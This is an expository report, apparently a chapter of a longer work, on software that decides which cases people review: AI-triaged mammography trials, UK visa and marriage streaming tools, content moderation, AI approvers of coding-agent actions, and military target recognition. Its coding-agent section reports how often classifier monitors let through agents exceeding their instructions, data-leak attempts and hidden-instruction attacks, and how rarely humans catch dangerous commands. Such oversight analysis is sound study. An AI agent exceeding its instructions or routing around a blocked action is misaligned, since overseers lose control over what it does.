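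The sessions were short: about 10 minutes in the experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, about 20 in the one with clinicians, and just under an hour in the one by Fügener and colleagues. Radiologists read images for much longer, and those in the workshops that Mou and colleagues cite were less accurate by late morning.

Handling deferred cases for months could change an expert's skill. A radiologist who sees hundreds of difficult mammograms might get better at reading them or gradually lose her sense of what a normal one looks like. To find out, researchers could randomly assign radiologists to read either deferred mammograms or an ordinary mix for a year, and test both groups every few months on the same unfiltered set.

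## Trials of AI triage in medical screening

Breast screening programmes in Sweden, Denmark and Germany have used AI to sort mammograms for about a year or more, so their results include any effects on radiologists that a one-hour experiment would miss.

In Sweden and Denmark, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. This is algorithmic triage, a term for any automatic sorting of cases by how much human attention they get. The AI had less authority than in the deferral systems described so far, because a radiologist still read every image and could overrule the software. A trial of going from two readers to one is therefore only weak evidence about going from one to none.

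### One radiologist or two

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes.

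*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single radiologist. That would cut the average number of readings per woman from 2 to about 1.1, or by about 45%, and the measured reduction was 44.3%.

Screening also found more cancers in the AI group. Among the first 80,033 women, the detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group, a difference that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as not quite statistically significant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports rates of 6.4 and 5.0 for the whole trial, an increase of 29%.

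Those figures don't show how many cancers each group missed. Missed cancers may appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next examination is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports these cancers after two years of follow-up. The counts in this table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which contains the trial's announcement.

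| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### What the margin allows

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it tested whether the new method was at most slightly worse than the old one. This design suits a change meant mainly to save labour. The researchers set a margin of 20%, so they had to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was less than 1.2 times the rate without it. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because the upper end is just below 1.2, the trial narrowly showed non-inferiority.

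The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The 12% reduction in the announcement is correct for the women in the trial but could easily be due to chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a real reduction of that size. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger because that difference was statistically significant.

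The 20% margin is also looser than it sounds, because many interval cancers grow after the examination and no reader could have found them. ecancer cites estimates that 20% to 30% could have been spotted on the earlier mammogram. By that estimate, double reading overlooked between 0.35 and 0.53 visible cancers per 1,000 women. A 20% rise in all interval cancers would add another 0.35, so the margin would have allowed overlooked cancers to rise by two thirds or more. The observed rate fell, which is reassuring, but a finding of non-inferiority does not show hospitals that the two methods are equally good.

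The AI group in the MASAI trial had both triage and marks on the images, so we cannot tell which was responsible for the results. The marks may have helped radiologists find extra cancers while the loss of a second reader may have caused them to miss a few, and the trial measured only the combined effect. Researchers could separate the two effects with four groups: triage alone, marks alone, both, and neither. For now, a hospital that introduced triage without the marks could not rely on MASAI as evidence that this was safe.

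The cut between 9 and 10 was part of the trial's method, but what a score of 10 means depends on the vendor's software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares Transpara 1.7, the version in MASAI, with the newer 2.1 on past examinations. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under the same rule, an update would therefore halve the share of these cancers that get only one reader, from 12.9% to 6.5%. That is a welcome change, but a future update could move the share in the other direction without anyone touching the threshold. (For interval cancers, the two versions hardly differed.)

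The researchers acknowledge that they tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country, and that their radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says that programmes should introduce AI cautiously and keep monitoring it, because its effects may vary between regions and over time. Jessie Gommers adds that the results do not support replacing radiologists, since at least one radiologist still read every examination.

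### The Danish rollout

The Capital Region of Denmark introduced a similar rule in November 2021, for all women and without a control group. Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (2024), compared 60,751 women screened in the year or so before the change with 58,246 screened in the eleven months after it. Mammograms counted as low-risk if they scored 5 or less, a limit the programme raised to 7 in May 2022. A single radiologist, from a group of 19 senior breast radiologists, read each low-risk mammogram. Two radiologists read each of the others and could consult the AI.

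Cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women, the recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests) fell from 3.09% to 2.46%, and radiologists did 33.5% fewer readings. However, the median time since a woman's last screening had also grown, from 845 to 993 days, which gave tumours almost five more months to develop. To account for this, Vejborg (2026), in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, compares women who had waited for similar lengths of time. Detection was higher with AI in all three groups, though only one difference was statistically significant. The longer wait therefore probably does not explain the whole increase.

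The fall in recalls is less convincing. Vejborg, who heads the programme, gives a recall rate of 2.5% for the previous screening round. The 3.09% just before the AI was introduced was therefore unusually high, and the rate may have returned to normal on its own.

Recalls affect workload as well as the women recalled. Vejborg estimates that examining one recalled woman takes as much work as 30 to 50 readings. In MASAI's first analysis, the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it. By her estimate, for every 1,000 women screened, the two extra recalls would add as much work as 60 to 100 readings, while triage saved nearly 900 readings. A larger rise in recalls in another programme could offset much more of the saving.

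In Denmark, radiologists always make the final decision. If the AI and the radiologist disagree, or two radiologists do, the case goes to a consensus discussion or a third radiologist, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*. Over just more than 13 months, radiologists reading alone recalled 215 of the 53,438 women with low-risk mammograms, and 14 of those recalled had cancer. All 14 cancers were new or had changed since the previous examination. The radiologists could compare the mammograms with earlier images, which the AI did not have.

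Those 14 cancers are what the one remaining reader contributed, about one for every 3,800 low-risk mammograms. Giving the AI earlier images might not help it find them. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 3D mammograms in which adding earlier images made no significant difference to the AI's accuracy. The 14 also don't include any cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed. Lauritzen and colleagues waited only about six months after the last examinations for diagnoses, and in February 2026 Vejborg listed interval cancers as the next subject to study.

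### Faster reading in Germany

In PRAIM, the German study reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, two radiologists still read every woman's mammograms. Software from the vendor Vara tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal before anyone read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a feature called the safety net warned any radiologist who had just judged the images to be normal. The developers had chosen the thresholds for both features using past German examinations.

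Radiologists still viewed every image, but their median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged images, compared with 30 seconds for examinations with no AI verdict.

After statistical adjustment, the study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, while recall rates were about the same (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000). The adjustment was essential because radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations with the AI software and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. As a result, the group without AI included a disproportionate share of the women with cancer.

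The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis to give more weight to examinations that, based on the AI's tag and the pair of radiologists, were about equally likely to fall in either group. To check the method, they applied it to a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8% (confidence interval −9.9% to +11.6%). That makes a large remaining bias less likely, but a randomised trial would not have needed the correction.

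The safety net appears only after a radiologist has made a judgment, which limits automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine. The "normal" tag appears before the judgment, and the researchers suggest that it may even exploit this bias usefully, by discouraging needless recalls. The same bias could also make a radiologist overlook a cancer in a tagged image. The study followed women for at least 200 days, which is too short to count the interval cancers that would reveal such misses. It also did not establish whether radiologists were right to reject about half of the warnings they saw. The researchers plan to examine those cases after two to three years of follow-up.

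### What the extra cancers mean

All three programmes found more cancers with AI, but some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have harmed the woman. Women with such cancers are then treated unnecessarily. The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never will.

In Germany, the AI group had one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 0.6 per 1,000 of that increase was DCIS. Detection of DCIS rose by 68%, while the 8% rise in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. The Danish counts imply that DCIS and invasive cancers each rose by a little over 0.6 per 1,000. The German researchers argue that some of the DCIS would have turned up later as invasive cancer, so finding it early could be a benefit. They accept that only longer follow-up can show how much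 of the early detection was beneficial.

The Swedish trial is a better test because it counted interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers at screening than the control group but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start, yet after two years doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Some of the 65 extra cancers are probably slow-growing ones that the control group's next screening will find. Others may be overdiagnosed, and a few could be due to chance.

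The European expert panel argues that the extra cancers found in the Swedish trial suggest real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found higher sensitivity for invasive cancer but not for in-situ cancer. These findings make the Swedish result less worrying than the German one, although a small invasive cancer can also be harmless if it grows slowly enough. Lång says that later screening rounds with the same women will help show the long-term benefits and risks. If the number of cancers found in the control group catches up in those rounds, the AI mostly found cancers earlier, while a lasting difference would point to overdiagnosis.

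None of these studies measured deaths from breast cancer, which screening is meant to reduce, and a trial of MASAI's size could hardly have done so. *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), a report in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman based on BBC interviews, says that screening prevents about 1,300 deaths a year among the more than two million women who attend in the UK. At that rate, screening would prevent about 34 deaths in each half of MASAI. If AI made screening 10% more effective, it would prevent three or four more, far too few to detect. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Lång calls interval cancers a central measure of how well screening works, which is a reasonable defence of using them instead of deaths.

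### Removing the last reader

According to a calculation in the German study, readings would have fallen by 56.7% if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged as normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

This result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the reader, because it compares a package of changes with ordinary double reading. The package includes the safety net, whose warnings led to extra diagnoses and so make removing the reader look almost harmless. A hospital that already uses the software needs to know what it would lose if radiologists stopped reading the images tagged "normal". In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations had that tag, and 20 of them had cancer. Removing the readers would therefore have spared 1,885 women a needless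 recall and missed 20 cancers, or about 1.2% of all those found. People would disagree about whether that exchange is acceptable, and the software's accuracy cannot settle the question.

The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images as accurately as before, even though a larger share of them would look suspicious. The figures also exclude cancers that nobody noticed in the tagged images.

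Other evidence on low-risk mammograms has similar gaps. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, 1.8% of the cancers found at screening were among the 70% of examinations with the lowest risk scores. The Spanish study that Allegretto reports tested reading low-risk mammograms without a radiologist, but those mammograms also had standard double reading, so the women did not have to rely on the AI's result. The Danish team had also simulated a system that used no radiologist for the lowest-risk group and automatically recalled the highest-risk group. Its sensitivity was 69.7%, close to the 70.8% for double reading. When the team introduced AI in practice, they kept a radiologist for both groups.

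Autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays applies the same approach outside breast screening. The software writes the report if it is confident that an X-ray is normal and passes all other images to a radiologist. This is harder than clearing mammograms because the software must rule out many different diseases. Abnormal images are also common, since hospital patients often have an X-ray because they are already ill.

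In an invented example, a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 400 are normal. It sets the threshold so that the software wrongly clears 1% of the abnormal images, and at that setting the software correctly clears 30% of the normal ones. The software clears 126 X-rays by itself, 6 of them wrongly, and radiologists read the other 874. In a batch of 1,000 screening mammograms, 6 of which show cancer, software with the same error rates would clear about 298 and miss about one cancer in every 17 such batches. It clears many more images and makes far fewer mistakes on the mammograms because so few of the women have cancer.

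Confident mistakes would go straight into the patient's report. Jones and colleagues give the example of fluid around the lung in a patient with no chest tube.

### The British trial

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) began recruiting in Cambridge in November 2026 and will expand to about 30 sites. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets a target of 660,000 women, divided equally among three groups:

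| Group | How the images are read |
|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | Two human readers |
| AI as second reader | One human reader, followed by the AI |
| AI triage | The AI first, then one human reader if the risk is low or two if it is high |

In all three groups, at least one person sees each image. Disagreements about whether to recall a woman go to arbitration, where a third expert or a panel decides. In the triage group, images with a very high AI score always go to arbitration, even if the human readers consider them normal. The registration does not specify the thresholds or who will set them.

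The design addresses several weaknesses of the earlier studies. Four AI companies are taking part, and the researchers randomly allocate one product to each centre. Near the end of the trial, they will compare the products on past mammograms from it. Radiologists in Germany chose which images to read with AI, which this trial prevents by assigning whole clinic days to a group. The researchers will also record how readers' performance varies with the AI threshold, batch length, time on task and experience.

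EDITH still won't separate the effect of triage from the effect of the AI's advice, because readers in the triage group know the AI's assessment before they decide. In the second-reader group, the human reads first, so the AI cannot influence that reading. But the two groups also differ in how many people read the high-risk images, so comparing them won't isolate the effect of the advice.

Based on MASAI, the researchers will count one extra cancer found per 1,000 women as a meaningful improvement. They will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000, a limit they set after consulting other researchers and representatives of patients and the public. With 220,000 women in each group, that would allow about 440 extra recalls. Sian Taylor-Phillips, who co-leads the trial, says it must guard against needless recalls and the overdiagnosis of mild disease. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real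 potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that AI will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

The first results will cover cancers found and women recalled, but not cancers missed. The researchers will count interval cancers over three years. They plan to enrol the last women in November 2028, so the count cannot be complete before late 2031. Many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

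## Records of triage in government offices, online platforms and AI agents

The screening programmes published their results as research. Triage by governments and companies is harder to study, because most of the evidence comes from inspections, lawsuits, freedom-of-information requests and the companies' own statistics. These records can show where a router sent people and what happened to them, but seldom what would have happened on another route, because nobody assigned the cases at random.

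### Visa applications in three colours

From 2015 to 2020, the Home Office, the British ministry in charge of immigration, sorted visa applications with a "streaming tool". The fullest account comes from Bolt (2017), in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*. Bolt was the independent inspector of the border and immigration system, and his team interviewed staff and examined several hundred files. The tool worked through a series of yes-or-no questions about each application and rated it green (low risk), amber or red. An official then granted or refused the visa. A person therefore decided every case, but the colour affected how much time that person had. These are the figures for visit visas at the Croydon office in January and February 2017, with the office's daily targets:

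| Rating | Applications | Refused | Decisions expected per official per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.6% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.9% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.4% | 25 |

In a working day of seven and a half hours, those targets allow 6 minutes for a green application and 18 for a red one. Amber and red applications also needed extra checks, such as phoning the applicant's employer or interviewing a sponsor in the UK. The colour could also affect who made the decision. Istanbul had a fourth rating, "super green", for applications that needed little or no judgment. These could go to more junior staff, at a rate of 100 a day.

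Managers had to check decisions that went against the colour rating, mainly refusals of green applications and approvals of red ones. Croydon made more than 3,600 such decisions in two months and had five managers to check them. Officials could usually avoid this check by following the rating, which gave them a reason to follow it. Bolt himself was concerned about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Managers told his inspectors that the rating was only a guide, but when the inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them.

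The Home Office rejected this criticism. It replied that officials had to assess every application before deciding, whatever its colour.

The refusal rates can't settle the disagreement. Officials refused red applications 14 times as often as green ones, but a tool that predicted risk well could produce the same gap without influencing anyone. Officials also granted nearly half of the red applications. For settlement visas, which let people live in the UK, Croydon granted 72% of red applications and 63% of amber ones, even though red was the worse rating.

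A better test arose by accident when, as Croydon staff recalled, somebody temporarily deleted a question from the tool and some applications that would normally have been rated green were rated amber. If officials refused these applications more often than similar ones rated green, the amber rating, or the extra checking that came with it, must have caused the difference.

Mistakes on green applications were the least likely to be discovered. Most applications were rated green and granted, but the required checks excluded these, and officials were instructed not to keep copies of the supporting documents. A manager later checking whether a green applicant should have received a visa would have had only the official's notes.

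Still We Rise's *We won! Home Office to stop using racist visa algorithm* (2020), a campaigners' account, says that the tool gave higher risk scores to people of certain nationalities, whose applications were then treated with more suspicion, took longer and were much more likely to fail. This pattern could sustain itself, because staff updated the tool with feedback from officials and records of people who had broken visa conditions. If officials look harder at applications rated red, they will find more wrong with them, and their feedback may cause the tool to keep rating similar applicants red.

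The tool first attracted public attention when a group of lawyers saw it on a visit to the visa centre in Sheffield, according to Computer Weekly. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, went to court, arguing that the tool was discriminatory and irrational. The Home Office maintained that it complied with the law, but withdrew the tool in August 2020, before the court had reviewed it, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether the tool was lawful or how far it influenced officials. While the tool was still in use, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* had urged the ministry to "demystify" it because of questions about its influence on officials.

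The visa service continued to route applications, and EIN, an immigration law news service, reports that an "interim workflow routing solution" replaced the tool in 2020. The service had about 1,400 staff and processed 1.29 million visit applications in the first nine months of 2022, so it could hardly have given all of them the same attention. *An inspection of visit visa operations*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found that the replacement appeared to comply with equality law.

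### Marriages and childcare benefits

British registrars must notify the Home Office of a planned marriage if either person is subject to immigration control. The Home Office looks for sham marriages, which couples enter only to get around immigration law. Since at least April 2019 an algorithm has sorted these notifications, according to Public Law Project, a legal charity. It uses eight risk factors to rate each couple green, meaning no investigation is needed, or red, meaning officials should investigate. *The Home Office Laboratory* names three of the factors: the couple's age difference, their shared travel and their behaviour in front of the registrar. Over one year spanning 2019 and 2020, registrars sent 16,600 notifications, and officials investigated 1,299 of the couples, or about 8%.

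This is closer to deferral than the visa tool was, because a green rating can close a case without an investigation. A red rating can put someone's immigration status at risk and lead to legal action or deportation (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2021).

openDemocracy obtained figures for a longer period, including years when staff sorted the referrals by hand. The Home Office dropped about 92,000 cases within the usual 28-day wait for a marriage licence. It extended another 15,000 for ten weeks and passed them to investigators. Only 1,319 marriages turned out to be shams, which is 1.2% of all referrals and at most about one in eleven of the extended cases. Most couples who had to wait and answer questions were therefore not found to be doing anything wrong.

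Officials also detained 2,400 of the people they investigated for suspected immigration offences, and 2,211 people were deported after a referral. The number of people deported exceeds the number of sham marriages. This comparison is not conclusive, because one sham marriage can involve two people with no right to stay, but some people were probably deported for other reasons. A router's referral to an investigator can change a person's life even if the original suspicion was wrong.

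These figures do not measure the algorithm's accuracy. They reflect the work of both staff and the algorithm, and nobody knows how many green couples were shams because officials did not investigate them. To measure accuracy, an outsider would need the share of shams among a random sample of green couples as well as among the red ones.

The Home Office has released information about the algorithm slowly and in part. The Information Rights Tribunal records that in December 2020 the ministry confirmed it had a triage model and an equality assessment, and disclosed two partly redacted annexes. The requester asked for a review in January 2021 and was told in June that the ministry stood by its position. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that the ministry had also redacted the list of eight criteria.

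According to Public Law Project, the tribunal later agreed that "there will be some indirect discrimination". Indirect discrimination means that a rule that looks neutral puts some groups at a disadvantage. Public Law Project then started a legal challenge. The BBC's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm* reports that the Home Office declined to discuss the details of the challenge with the BBC.

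The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which claims for childcare benefit its officials should review by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that being a foreign national raised a claimant's risk score, and that officials were not told why the model had selected a file. Without a reason, an official doesn't know what to check, which makes it hard to conclude that the suspicion is unfounded. Families could also lose their payments during an investigation. The model was one part of a wider scandal in which the authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Much of the harm came from strict repayment rules, which could make a family return a whole year's benefit over a small error.

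### Posts that no moderator sees

Online platforms let machines decide far more cases than governments do. The European Commission says the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how much content they take down and how often their automated systems make mistakes. It also says the first reports to use a common template, which makes platforms easier to compare, came out in 2026.

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and 94.1% of those removals involved no human review, Social Media Today reports. A person reviewed the other 6 million or so. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Drecksler (2026).

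The 94.1% figure is a share of removals, whereas coverage is the share of all cases the software decides. Coverage therefore includes posts that stay up because the software didn't flag them, and there are many more of those. In 2023 Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month for each reviewer, so coverage on a platform of that size must be very close to 100%.

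According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct". If the same rate applied to the roughly 98 million automated removals in the following six months, about 2.3 million of them were mistakes. The rate is TikTok's own figure and does not cover harmful posts that the software left up. TikTok gives no matching figure for human moderators, so we can't tell whether sending them more posts would reduce errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* gives a much higher error rate for Facebook and Instagram, about one in ten removals, but does not separate automated decisions from human ones. The two companies may also count errors differently.

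Apple leaves decisions about App Store advertisements to people. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* that Apple had 687 moderators and that the ads it removed had already been shown 12.3 million times in the EU. Human review can evidently let a lot through too, though ads and TikTok uploads are too different for a fair comparison.

Platforms usually choose posts for human review with two thresholds on a harm score, as in the mammogram system. They remove posts above the upper threshold, leave up posts below the lower one, and send the rest to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, use a mathematical model to show what this method leaves out.

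Routing posts by their average score can send reviewers the wrong ones, because an average doesn't show how much posts vary. In an invented example, half of the posts of type A do 1 unit of harm and half do 1 unit of good. Their average is zero, so the router defers them to reviewers. Of the posts of type B, 20% do 10 units of harm and 80% do 10 units of good. Their average is 6 units of good, so the router keeps them all without review. But a reviewer who can tell harmful posts from good ones improves the outcome by 0.5 units per post on type A and 2 units per post on type B.

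Fixed thresholds also don't account for the queue. A harmful post does damage while it waits for review, and each deferred post makes later ones wait longer. Lykouris and Weng therefore estimate how much harm a review would prevent over the time a post is likely to be in view. They defer the post only if that estimate, after weighting, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. They prove that if posts stay in view four times as long, the upper bound on the average loss under this rule doubles, whereas the loss could quadruple if the software or the reviewers handled every post alone. The rule also means that a post that would get a human review when the queue is short may not get one when it is long.

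A third difficulty is that the software learns from human reviews, so it learns only about the posts it defers. If it wrongly treats a new kind of abuse as harmless, it will leave those posts up without review and may never get the evidence to correct itself. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a second reason to defer. When the software is too unsure whether a type of post should stay up, it sends one example to the front of the review queue. Only one such post may wait at a time, which keeps these reviews from taking up all the reviewers' time. This resembles the randomly assigned fraud alerts that Alves and colleagues suggest, except that the software chooses the posts for what it can learn from them.

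The model assumes that reviewers always recognise harm correctly. Real moderators make mistakes, and software trained on their labels will learn those mistakes too.

### When a coding agent asks permission

A coding agent is an AI program that writes software and acts on a computer, for example by running commands or deleting files. For these agents, the router decides whether an action can go ahead or must wait for a person. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file.

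The agent may also stop because it is unsure what the user wants. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic notes that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments. The data omit questions it should have asked but didn't, and an AI model classified the stops.

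The same study found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from reviewing actions the router sent them to stepping in when they noticed a problem, which works only if they are watching.

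Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this rate does not by itself show carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do object when there is something substantial to read. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often. The sample was not representative, and people may not describe their own habits accurately.

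Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a separate AI model that judges each action, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

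People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that it blocked. Adding a person to check everything that the classifier allowed would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing to lose, so they may have read less carefully than a developer looking after a company's real database would.

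Since August 2026, this classifier has been the default approver in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version. In that version, actions that only read information and edits within the user's project go ahead without a check. For other actions, a quick filter flags suspicious ones, and a slower step reconsiders those. The filter alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second step reduces that to 0.4%. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

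OpenAI's agent, Codex, has a similar system called Auto-review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the system changes who reviews the agent's actions but gives the agent no new permissions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area called a sandbox and needed no approval. Before Auto-review, the other 720 would have interrupted a person. The AI reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. The agent found another way forward in 4 of the refused cases and the other 3 went to a person.

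The companies have published these error rates for dangerous actions:

| System | Test | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, earlier version | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Claude Code, earlier version | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Codex | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
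| Codex | Artificial attacks using hidden instructions | 0.7% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products. Only the first row is based on real incidents, and with 52 cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that this version was better for people who had switched off all approvals, but arguably worse for anyone who had been checking every action carefully. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their system does not guarantee security.

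Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had also approved, which suggests that it rarely refuses requests unnecessarily. But if those users approved requests without reading them, as the tests on Claude Code suggest many do, the reviewer's agreement with them is weak evidence that the actions were safe.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in how risky their projects were. The comparison also excluded unflagged sessions, and an AI model graded the harm. When Anthropic changed the default, it could have made a fairer comparison by first giving the new setting to a random half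 of its users.

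## Confidence thresholds and human judgment in military targeting

Armed forces also use software to choose which cases a person decides. In targeting, each case is an object or person that a weapon might strike. Governments publish little about how well this works. Some of the evidence comes from official inquiries, and much of the rest comes from journalists, who often rely on anonymous officers.

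### From a sensor to an operator's cue

Automatic target recognition is software that searches sensor data for objects of military interest, such as tanks or missile launchers. It typically works in five steps:

1. A camera, heat sensor or radar records an area.
2. A detector picks out everything that might be an object of interest.
3. A classifier scores each object for each class, for example 0.83 for "tank" and 0.12 for "truck".
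4. The software compares the top score with a threshold.
5. If the score is high enough, the operator gets a cue, usually a labelled box on a screen, and decides what to do about it.

When an object's confidence score falls below the threshold, the system produces no cue and so rules the object out without human review. A mammogram system works the same way if it clears low-risk images by itself and sends the rest to a radiologist.

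In a hypothetical example, a drone surveys 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. With a loose threshold, the software detects 90% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other objects. With a strict threshold, those figures fall to 70% and 0.2%.

| Threshold | Real targets cued | False cues | Share of cues that are real | Real targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90 | 198 | 31% | 10 |
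| Strict | 70 | About 20 | 78% | 30 |

At the loose threshold, more than two-thirds of the cues are false even though the false-alarm rate is only 2%, because there are 99 other objects for every real target. The strict threshold looks much better to the operator, since most of the cues on her screen are right. But it also misses 30 targets instead of 10, and she can't correct those misses the way she can reject a false cue, because the software never marks them for her.

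The threshold also affects how carefully the reviewer can look at each cue. If she has two hours, she can spend 25 seconds on each cue at the loose threshold and 80 seconds at the strict one. Suppose she recognises every real target and rejects 90% of the false cues. She then accepts about 20 wrong targets at the loose threshold and 2 at the strict one. If she is hurried and rejects only half of the false cues, those numbers rise to 99 and 10. A threshold that is acceptable with careful reviewers may therefore be disastrous if they are rushed, and a loose threshold makes rushing more likely.

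These results also depend on where the drone flies. Over an area with only 10 real targets among 10,000 objects, the strict threshold would give 7 true cues and 20 false ones. Nearly three-quarters of the cues would be wrong, although neither the software nor the threshold had changed. A test on a range full of tanks therefore says little about how many cues will be right in a town. (Chow's rule could set the cut-off from the cost of each kind of error, but somebody would have to price a civilian's death against a missed tank.)

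### Patriot in 2003

The best official record concerns Patriot, an American air-defence system that can identify incoming missiles and fire at them automatically. In friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado. Patriot's computer had used the aircraft's flight path to classify it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for this class were very broad because they had to cover many different missiles from around the world. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the battery was still waiting for the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace.

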